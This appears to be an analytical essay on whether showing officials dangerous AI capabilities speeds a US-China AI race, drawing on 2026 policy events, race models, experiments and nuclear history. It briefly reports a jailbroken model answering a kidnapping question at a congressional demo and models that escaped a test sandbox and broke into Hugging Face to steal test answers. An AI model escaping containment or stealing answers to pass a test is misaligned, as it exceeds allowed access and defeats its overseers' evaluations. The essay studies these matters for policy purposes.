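# Do demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities speed up a national-security race?

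## What is shown to officials, and the two arguments about its effect

AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers regularly show officials the harm that AI systems can do, through published test results, closed-door briefings for legislators, live demonstrations and accident reports. Most hope that officials who have seen the danger will slow the technology down, or at least attach conditions to it. Critics fear that an official who watches an AI system break into a computer network may instead want to have it before a rival state does.

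In the spring of 2026, one model seemed to have both effects in Washington. In April the US company Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement helped turn a White House hostile to regulation towards reviewing new models before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). But on 21 May, President Trump postponed signing an executive order on these reviews. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*, 2026). He signed it twelve days later. The final text (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) lets developers volunteer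 their models for up to 30 days of government access, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

The model's skill at hacking may have led to the review, to the reluctance to review, or to both. It may also have led to neither, if the White House would have reached much the same position without it.

### Two kinds of demonstration

A dangerous-capability demonstration is a test, live showing, published finding or documented incident that lets officials see an AI system do something harmful. The definition includes accidents as well as staged demonstrations, because officials learn from both. It excludes forecasts and speeches, such as a warning that a future system might design a weapon, because they don't show a system doing anything.

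In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers test whether a system has the skills to cause extreme harm and, separately, whether it is inclined to use them harmfully. A system can have one without the other. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if it would usually succeed at the task when it tried, so a model may be able to talk somebody through making a bioweapon and still refuse to do it.

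A demonstration of offensive capability shows how someone could use an AI system to harm others. In April 2026, researchers from a counterterrorism centre of the US Department of Homeland Security let members of the House of Representatives question AI models without their built-in safeguards. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress. It answered in under three seconds with ways to find the victim and the best places to carry out the kidnapping, according to *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico report reprinted by the committee.

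A misbehaviour demonstration shows an AI system acting against the people who run it, for example by deceiving them. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

That incident also shows how the two kinds can overlap, and mixed cases like it carry both labels. The test measured hacking skill, and OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work, but nobody had asked them to attack another company. One official could conclude that OpenAI cannot contain its own systems, while another could note that OpenAI has systems able to get into a live production database without help. OpenAI drew a lesson like the second when it wrote that capabilities so far "theoretical" do apply in real-world settings.

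### The argument that demonstrations accelerate a race

The critics' argument, which can be called the accelerant argument, runs as follows.

1. Officials infer power from danger: a thing that can do great harm must be worth having.
2. They judge that power relative to rivals, so that what counts is who has more of it.
3. They expect rivals to go on developing it whatever their own state does.
4. Therefore they race.

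The inference from danger to power is quite plausible, because the same abilities appear on lists of hazards and lists of strategic assets. Shevlane and colleagues name nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks able to disable an enemy's means of retaliation, as possible sources of a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly a lead that no rival could resist. A defence ministry briefed on the hazards therefore also learns about the assets, and some officials have a use for them. According to *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, companies will use models like Mythos almost entirely to defend themselves, whereas governments are the only legitimate actors with reasons to find software flaws, hide them and exploit them.

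This inference applies less well to demonstrations of misbehaviour. A model that deceives its operators is a poor weapon, although officials may see it as a strong one with a defect that engineers will soon fix.

Officials sometimes compare the power they are shown with a rival's. In May 2026 Anthropic gave the House homeland security committee a live demonstration of Mythos. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, one person who attended said that "members on both sides were focused on preserving U.S. advantage in AI", which mostly meant the American edge in computing power. Three weeks earlier the same committee had hosted the session on models without safeguards, and the members Politico quoted afterwards talked about guardrails and about the wrong person getting hold of the tools. The reactions may have differed because anyone can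 download the models shown in April, so they gave the United States no lead to protect, while Mythos belonged to one American company. Two briefings are weak evidence for that explanation, but they show that officials don't automatically think about rivals.

The expectation that rivals will proceed regardless is the weakest premise. A demonstration in Washington does not show what Beijing intends, so officials must already hold that expectation. Even where it is correct, racing follows only if slowing down would lose the lead. Chris McGuire, who served on the National Security Council under President Biden, made this point in GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, saying that American willingness to regulate or hold back such models depends on China being several months away from its own version. At the time, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at about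 seven months. On McGuire's reasoning, a state with a large enough lead can pause even if it expects its rival to continue.

How long a pause an official will accept depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI systems begin to improve AI very quickly. An official who agrees has no time to pause, and the accelerant argument holds. But an official who thinks the advantage from AI will build up slowly can accept every premise about the rival and still decline to race.

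### The argument that demonstrations make restraint possible

Those who give the demonstrations mostly rely on a different chain, here called the caution argument.

1. Officials learn that the danger falls on the builder as well as on everyone else.
2. They have the means to act on what they have learned.
3. Rivals can learn the same thing.
4. Therefore restraint becomes possible.

The caution argument has a more modest conclusion than the accelerant argument. It is about what officials could do after seeing a demonstration, while the accelerant argument is a prediction about what they will do. A single government that sees a demonstration and races anyway therefore does not refute the caution argument.

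Misbehaviour demonstrations support the claim about the builder most directly, since they bear on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The people closest to the systems have begun to talk this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki works with these models every day, though, and an hour's briefing may not impress the stakes on a minister as strongly. Offensive demonstrations can also support that claim, because rival states run much of the same software. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised Mythos with the heads of American banks as a threat to their own systems.

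The essay *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes, and then questions, the common hope that a warning shot will wake politicians up and lead to laws. Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attacked that hope in *Against Wake-Up Calls* in March 2025. He argued that near misses win little political attention, and that AI's part in a cyberattack or an epidemic may come to light only after everyone has moved on. Worse, the first warning to get through may concern a side issue and lock policy onto it. He compared this to France's Maginot Line, a costly answer to the previous war.

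Mythos counts against the point about near misses. Bessent convened the bankers three days after the announcement, according to GZERO Media, although no catastrophe had occurred. The worry about the wrong remedy has held up better. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) observes that a few weeks' head start might have been all that software defenders needed, whereas vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer to prepare. If a government concluded from Mythos that it should ask for a few weeks' delay, that delay would be too short to prepare for a biological threat.

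The weakest premise is that rivals can learn the same thing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) offers some support, noting that a country may find it in its own interest to tell others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. But it adds that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. A suspicious rival will want to see how the system works, which the owner has strong reason to withhold. Even if rivals saw the same demonstration, they might draw different conclusions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and different parties are likely to reach different views of how it alters the balance of power. Neither side could easily check that the other had slowed down.

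Each argument is therefore weakest where it concerns the other state, which is also the starting point for formal models of races. The demonstration leaves out information about that state, so officials rely on the outlook they already have. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky called the two main outlooks the caution frame, where the question is whether haste will hurt everyone, and the competition frame, where the question is who will build powerful AI first.

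### Five responses, and which of them count as racing

"The government reacted" is too coarse a description to test either argument. Five kinds of response need separating.

| Response | What the government does | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Slows, conditions or forbids development or release | A compulsory test before release |
| Defence | Protects potential targets | Patching software, screening DNA orders |
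| Denial | Keeps the capability from rivals | Export controls, secrecy |
| Acquisition | Obtains the capability for the state's own use | A contract between the developer and an intelligence agency |
| Acceleration | Speeds development | Money, deregulation, a state project |

Racing means acquisition or acceleration that a state undertakes to stay ahead of a rival, sacrificing some safety to do so. A tax agency that buys a model to catch fraud is not racing, because it is not trying to stay ahead of a rival. A subsidy for data centres that leaves every safety test in place may be acceleration without being racing. Denial is not racing under this definition, although the state it targets may well see it as hostile and speed up in response.

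One event often sets off several responses at once, partly because government offices have different jobs. The security establishment (the defence, intelligence and national-security officials of a state, with the legislators who oversee them) includes people who break into foreign networks and people who protect domestic ones, and a model that finds software flaws is useful to both. In May 2026 the National Security Agency, which does both kinds of work, was using Mythos, while the main civilian cyber-defence agency was not, according to CyberScoop. One response can also give people a reason to support another. If McGuire is right that America can hold models back only while China trails, then a politician who wants restraint has a motive to vote for denial.

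An invented case shows how the coding works. A company shows the energy ministry of country A that its new model can shut down the controllers in electrical substations. Over the next three months, the ministry orders utilities to replace the controllers (defence), and the company postpones release by sixty days at the ministry's request (restraint). The trade ministry bars exports of the chips that run the model to country B (denial). A's signals-intelligence agency takes out a licence for a version that never refuses an order (acquisition). Parliament funds new data centres and exempts the models trained there from safety testing, and the bill's sponsor says this is needed so that B does not develop such models first (acceleration).

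The data-centre bill counts as racing because it is aimed at a rival and sacrifices safety. The licence might also count, depending on what the agency wants it for. If the agency wants to test A's own grid, the licence is closer to defence; if it wants to get into B's grid before B can get into A's, and skips its usual checks to do so, it is racing. The sixty-day delay still counts as restraint, even if another response was more prominent. If the data-centre bill had been in draft since the previous year, it would still be racing, but the demonstration would not have caused it.

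### Telling cause from coincidence

Most real cases resemble that last version, because the race was under way before most of the demonstrations. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that without action the United States would probably lose its leadership in AI to China within a decade (Responsible Statecraft, *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, sought to keep the country several generations ahead in semiconductors and AI (The Wire China, *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, 2026). Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that many policymakers began to believe in 2022 that less safety oversight would bring security through dominance. Eighteen days before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Trump administration published a framework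 that gave AI companies largely free rein so that they would outpace China.

That history does not settle the matter for the sceptic, because "the race" covers both commercial and technological rivalry with China and the security establishment's control over AI. The rivalry clearly came before the demonstrations, but the control may not have, and it is the more likely place to find an effect. In March 2025, Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* could still argue that the American security establishment had barely moved into AI. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget, and when Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. By August 2026, Leicht's *Locked Down* described control over AI policy shifting from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence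 agencies, and attributed the shift to officials acting on narrow security fears, one domain at a time.

Another difficulty is that companies gain from seeming powerful. Scholars of technology have long worried that warnings about a technology make its marketing more credible, and Lee Vinsel coined the word "CritiHype" for such criticism. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* discusses the complaint. Leicht adds that leading developers can use close ties with government to shut out newcomers, that defence firms want contracts, and that safety advocates look for a message Republicans will accept. These motives don't make a demonstration false, but they do mean that officials seldom see one without also hearing a pitch. Anthropic sent the head of its testing group and a member of its national-security policy team to the May briefing in the House, and an outsider cannot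 tell whether the demonstration or the staff turned the conversation to computing power.

Companies also choose what to reveal. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if disclosure brings an arbitrary crackdown, executives who find a dangerous ability in their next model might hesitate to tell the government. The known cases would then over-represent findings that companies thought were safe or profitable to share.

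Officials' stated reasons deserve the same suspicion. China is a convenient reason for a president who already dislikes regulation and whose allies in the technology industry are lobbying against an order. Safety can be an equally convenient reason. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that a company's chances of getting a model past the White House in 2026 depended at least as much on good relations with the government as on any safety standard. A growing number of voters also feared that AI would take their jobs, and many blamed data centres for expensive electricity. GZERO Media counted this public opinion, alongside Mythos, among the pressures for regulation.

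Talk alone can also alarm a security establishment, without any demonstration. Tom Johansmeyer, in RUSI's *AI and Cyber* (2025), recalls that two analysts at RAND, an American research institute, announced the coming of "cyberwar" in 1993, when the commercial internet hardly existed. The idea shaped thinking for about twenty years before the scholar Thomas Rid argued that no such war had ever taken place, and it persisted even after that. Johansmeyer expected AI to follow the same path. He now looks too dismissive of AI's hacking skill, given what models did in 2026, but the history he recounts is still a reason for caution when a policy follows a demonstration, because the demonstration may have added little.

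Drafts and dates help most in telling whether a demonstration caused a policy or merely coincided with it. A measure is decent evidence of an effect if officials had not planned it before the demonstration and it fits the particular ability shown. An order to patch the software that a model has just broken into meets both conditions, unlike another round of data-centre subsidies. Private records, such as minutes and internal memos, count for more than speeches, especially when they show an official changing position despite an earlier commitment or a political interest.

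Comparisons between officials or between governments would be better evidence still. Several senior members of the House committee, including its top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, missed the Mythos briefing in May, so in principle one could compare the later votes and statements of members who attended with those of members who didn't. The comparison would be rough, since members choose which briefings to attend and staff tell the absent ones what happened. One could also compare how different governments respond to the same finding, or how one government responds to a hacking demonstration in one month and a misbehaving model in another. If the accelerant argument is right, hacking demonstrations should be followed by new purchases and funding, and officials should name the rival in private papers as well as in public. If the caution argument is right, demonstrations of misbehaviour should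 be followed by conditions on development that stay in place after officials are next reminded of the rival's progress.

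## What models and experiments say about revealing a capability in a race

Officials who have seen an AI system do something dangerous must decide whether to hurry or hold back. Roughly, a state races if

*gain in the chance of winning × value of winning > added chance of disaster × loss from the disaster.*

As an invented example, suppose that racing raises a state's chance of winning by 0.3, that winning is worth 100, that racing adds 0.02 to the chance of a disaster, and that the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. The state expects to gain 30 and lose 20, so it races, but demonstrations can change these numbers.

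| What officials believe | Expected gain from racing | Expected loss from racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | Race |
| A hacking demonstration doubles the value of winning | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | Race |
| A deception demonstration raises the added risk to 0.08 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.08 × 1,000 = 80 | Hold back |
| Both demonstrations | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 0.08 × 1,000 = 80 | Hold back |
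| Both, but the rival will run the danger anyway | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | Race |

Deception outweighs hacking in the fourth row only because of the numbers chosen. Once the prize doubles, the state races unless the added risk exceeds 0.06.

The last row is the troubling one because the officials believe all the evidence of deception and still race. The added risk is the extra danger created by the state's own racing. If officials expect the rival to build the same treacherous system whatever they do, most of the danger will exist anyway, and their racing adds less to it. They race because they think holding back would make them almost no safer.

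The inequality treats the rival's behaviour as given, but the rival is making the same calculation about the other side. Working out which choices the two sides will settle on requires game theory.

### News about who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races builds on. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

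For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 performs at 0.4. It loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which performs at 0.5, and everyone then faces an 80% chance of disaster.

A team scores 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds safely. At full enmity, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

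Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones have less need to, so a reckless team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, a reckless team can win whenever the race is close. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, because any more caution would tempt the runner-up to drop its own precautions and overtake. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, however skilled both teams are.

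Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when enmity is lower and skill matters little compared with risk-taking. With enmity and maximum capability both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. They therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in such cases, and to keep it secret when enmity or capability is high.

On this account, a government makes a tight race more dangerous by showing the world what its best AI system can do. But the model assumes that the better performer always wins, which real research does not guarantee. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2023) drops that assumption and finds that the conclusion often reverses.

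They add a parameter called decisiveness, written *m*, for how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If two states perform at *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and over 99% when it is 50. When *m* is low, luck mostly determines who wins, so a state gains little by cutting corners. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

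Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three settings, in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up. But states that discover they are nearly level cut safety sharply to get ahead.

Which effect dominates depends on how decisive the race is, measured by *m*. In the paper's main example, where enmity is high, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and less dangerous when it is below 6. As luck comes to matter more, two states that know they are level see that they gain less by cutting corners, and both quickly restore their precautions. A state that knows only that it is weak keeps taking risks for longer. The warning from 2013 therefore holds only in highly decisive races between states that would lose a lot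 from each other's success.

Nobody can measure decisiveness directly. The article suggests that it is low in the early stages of research and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. Decisiveness has probably risen in frontier AI, since developers now improve their models largely by extending methods that already work. That makes the pessimistic result more relevant than it was in 2013. But an official can't use the model to determine whether the seven-month American lead that Epoch AI estimated in spring 2026 means the competitors are far apart or close.

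The article illustrates its model with two events from October 1957. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, boasted without proof that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials privately thought they were far behind and built missiles quickly. That same month, the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik, showing that it was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower revived the delayed American satellite project. The article classes the missile case as a wide gap under private information and the satellite case as a narrow gap under public information. Its model associates both combinations with high risk.

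The two cases seem to fit neatly, but they involve the same two governments in the same month, so it is hard to tell which mechanism moved the Americans. In the missile case, Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have avoided a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities, which were far smaller than the Americans feared. An AI company that hints at a frightening unreleased model without letting anyone test it invites similar guesswork.

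They also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk, since states that believe a race is decisive will act as if it were. Their 2023 example, excitement about language models, now looks like a poor one. But the mechanism is still plausible, and it is another way demonstrations can do harm. An official who sees one spectacular result may conclude that the race is nearly over and that every month counts.

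In the same model, the race is never more dangerous when states don't know even their own capability than when they do. This is a poor argument against developers testing their own systems, because they need tests to find out what is wrong with those systems. A state in the model needs no such tests, since it simply picks its safety level.

### News about the prize and the danger

In both models, states can learn only who is ahead. The value of winning and the harm from a disaster are fixed, and every state knows them. Officials who watch a demonstration also revise their estimates of both. A legislator who sees an AI system break into a network learns a little about her country's position in the race and rather more about what such a system is useful for.

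In side calculations, Emery-Xu and colleagues vary both enmity and the average harm from a disaster. Enmity in their model partly reflects how much power the technology would give a rival. More enmity either lowers safety or leaves it unchanged in all three settings, while greater average harm has the opposite effect. Other things being equal, a hacking demonstration should therefore make the race more dangerous, and a misbehaviour demonstration should make it safer.

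Two models from 2026 suggest that a larger prize encourages racing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China for RAND and finds that adding "wonder weapons" to the game worsens the competition. Adding cumulative risks, such as misuse or misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend), could create conditions for cooperation. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across intellectual work. They find that above a critical market size, the companies race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

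Modellers disagree about the danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared catastrophe does nothing to deter a race, however large it is. Suppose two players can each deploy AGI, the winner takes everything, and the system is safe with probability π. It is worth *V* to the winner, costs *I* to deploy, and does damage *D* to everybody if it fails. The player who deploys expects

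πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the player who waits expects

−(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying is better whenever πV exceeds *I*, whatever the size of *D*. This is the limiting case of the last row of the worked example, where a state's own added risk is zero. Tan concludes that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of existential ones, will fail to slow the race because they do not reduce the winner's prize.

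The two catastrophe terms cancel only under the strong assumption that a player gains no safety by waiting, because the rival deploys in its place with the same chance of failure. If waiting delays deployment, or leads the rival to wait as well, the terms differ and the size of *D* matters again. Tan's result therefore applies to officials who have already given up on influencing the other side.

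Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the opposite conclusion by relaxing this assumption. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or to pause and develop it with full safety. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of the system if it raced, and no chance if it paused. Losing control harms both states. The model expresses this harm as a multiple of the value of a safe victory, and the harm can exceed that value.

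Their formulas show how much the danger added by racing depends on whether the rival is racing too. In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with fairly little uncertainty about whether the technology will work, racing raises a state's chance of winning by about 32 percentage points whatever the rival does. It also raises the chance of catastrophe, from zero to about 12% if the rival has paused, but only from about 12% to 15% if the rival is racing.

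So a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but it will pause while the rival races only if losing control is about 8.9 times as bad. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 both pause. Roussel and colleagues call the range between those figures the Trust world, where both states would rather pause together but each races if it expects the other to.

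This bears on the caution argument. If officials used to think that losing control was as bad as winning is good, and a demonstration persuades them that it is three times as bad, a race is no longer certain. But they would pause only if they also believed that the rival had been persuaded and would act on it. A closed briefing for one country's legislators does little to create that belief, even if it frightens everyone in the room.

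A demonstration can also raise these thresholds. Certainty that the technology will work encourages racing, much as decisiveness does in the earlier model. If uncertainty about the technology were twice as high, the thresholds for two equal states would be only about 0.8 and 2.2. Officials who see an impressive result may become less uncertain, and would then need to be considerably more afraid before they paused.

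Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact and leave the two sides' differing beliefs about it to future work. They argue that concern is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. They write that expert warnings "triggered" political action, but the sequence they describe cannot show that, because other events could have caused both the warnings and the action.

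The models disagree partly because they look at decisions made at different times. Tan discusses *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that cooperation can hold when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says they model states that have not yet started racing, whereas Tan's own players are already racing and expect their opponent to accelerate. If that is the difference, a demonstration of misbehaviour is more likely to produce restraint early, before officials assume that their rival will accelerate.

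The more officials fear a catastrophe, the more reason they can have to race if they mistrust the other side. Tan shows that when each side thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than the rival's, the value of going first rises by a "saviour premium". This equals *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. If *D* is 1,000, and officials think their own system is 95% likely to be safe and the rival's 90%, the premium is 50. A demonstration that convinces them the catastrophe would be twice as bad raises it to 100.

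The models predict the effect of demonstrating hacking more clearly than the effect of demonstrating misbehaviour. In all of them, making the prize look larger encourages racing. Making the danger look larger encourages restraint only if officials think their own caution will change the outcome, and it encourages haste if they think the rival will cause the accident. Evidence that any developer could have a failure should therefore encourage restraint more than evidence that one company or country was careless.

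These forecasts leave out several ways governments can respond. Most of the models let a state choose how safe to be or whether to race, but none lets a state patch its software. If a hacking demonstration leads potential victims to repair the flaws that an AI model exploits, the AI model becomes less useful as a weapon and winning the race is worth less. In the worked example, repairs that brought the value of winning from 200 back to 100 would undo the whole effect of the demonstration.

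### Experiments, games and a small pilot

These models assume that people calculate correctly, which real people often don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people recruited online play a simple race in pairs, each acting as a technology company. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a 100-unit prize.

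Players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk, measured beforehand, would predict their choices. Both failed. Unsafe play was almost equally common at 60% and 90%, and risk appetite predicted nothing significant. (They added the 10% group later.)

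The remaining findings are exploratory because they come from a later search for other patterns. The most robust is that players tended to imitate their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, those who were behind played Unsafe more often, but the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without that control). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with those ahead a little more likely to play Unsafe again.

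If officials behave at all like these players, news that the rival is cutting corners would affect their decisions more than news that a danger they already consider grave is even worse. There are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to officials. The players stood to lose only their own winnings, whereas a national AI disaster would harm millions of people who had no say. The players also knew the exact maximum risk from the start, so the experiment didn't test how they would respond to alarming evidence partway through a race.

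Simulation games are closer to the setting in which officials work, but the evidence from them is much less rigorous. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies over several turns, and can keep their research secret or make it public. A facilitator decides the results of their actions, often with dice.

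No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI in the game because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost every session. Ignorance does not explain this, because at least 39 of the 43 sessions included people with expert knowledge of AI, and company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was. Governments that acted firmly on safety in the early turns sometimes shifted their attention to other goals later.

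When all research was public, the company teams almost always began to race. In quite a few sessions, the side in second place learned of the leader's progress through public research or espionage and attacked to stop the leader from finishing. This resembles the close, public race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, except that the losing side can use force. Impressive demonstrations could provoke such attacks, a risk that most of the formal models leave out. The exception is Root's model, in which the two countries can sabotage each other and the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable.

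These observations come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had written notes for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They had also designed the game, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. No comparison group played a version of the game without public research. Teams had victory conditions to meet and often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a cautious team could no longer benefit from waiting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list players from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses, but have no category for government officials. The sessions are best read as evidence that people who understand the danger can still race when the rules reward racing.

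A pilot study with 42 members of an online discussion group tested the effect of a frightening story. About half of them first imagined being the American president during a crisis. In the story, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China was about to give the AI control of its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. About eight of the people who read it (38%) authorised the strike.

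Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates, on average, for all four. They put the chance of an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons at 48%, compared with 39% in the other group. The averages were 28% and 23% for mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres, 19% and 13% for a robust joint pause, and 20% and 13% for a jointly monitored international project. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, which is weak evidence of a difference from so small a sample.

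The pilot measured what people expected to happen, not what they wanted or would vote for. Only people who read the scenario were asked about the strike, so we don't know how many would have authorised one after a milder story. The scenario was also fictional and included a threatening rival from the start, so we can infer little from it about how people respond to evidence of a dangerous system when China isn't mentioned.

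Opinion polls don't fill that gap either. Roussel and colleagues cite one in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll doesn't show what would change people's minds, or whether they would answer the same way after hearing that China was ahead. A more useful study would randomly assign legislative staff to see either a hacking result or a deception result, with or without a sentence about Chinese progress, and then ask them to divide a fixed budget among safety testing, cyber-defence and faster development.

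## Nuclear and biological weapons: when warnings and tests spurred or restrained states

Officials have faced this choice over nuclear and biological weapons, and many of their documents are now public. We can use them to check what the models predict will follow news of a larger prize or a greater danger, though the documents can't establish what a politician will do after watching an AI system break into a network.

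### The warnings that led to the bomb

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about uranium, in a letter he had worked on with the physicist Leo Szilard. The full text is in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*. Einstein told Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction would almost certainly be possible soon. Bombs might follow, though this was "much less certain", and a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. He asked for an official who could secure uranium ore and find money for experiments. Einstein mentioned Germany only at the end, writing that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized and that a Berlin institute with a link to a senior German official was repeating American experiments.

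Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was a forecast, not a demonstration, since nobody had yet produced a chain reaction, and it had much less effect than its fame suggests. The Army and Navy had already turned physicists away. Roosevelt set up a committee, which made its first grant, of $6,000, in February 1940 and agreed that April to proceed only in small steps, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) doubts that the letter much affected when the bomb arrived. Roosevelt had heard about fission before, and by early 1941 his committee thought a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon.

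The push came from Britain, where the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in March 1940 that about a pound of a rare form of uranium might be enough for a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they admitted that they had no information about a German project, but they still wanted production to start at once. They argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a British one, and that it would be too late to start building one after Germany had succeeded. They thought Britain should build the bomb even if it never meant to attack with it. They also asked for secrecy, because any rumour "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines".

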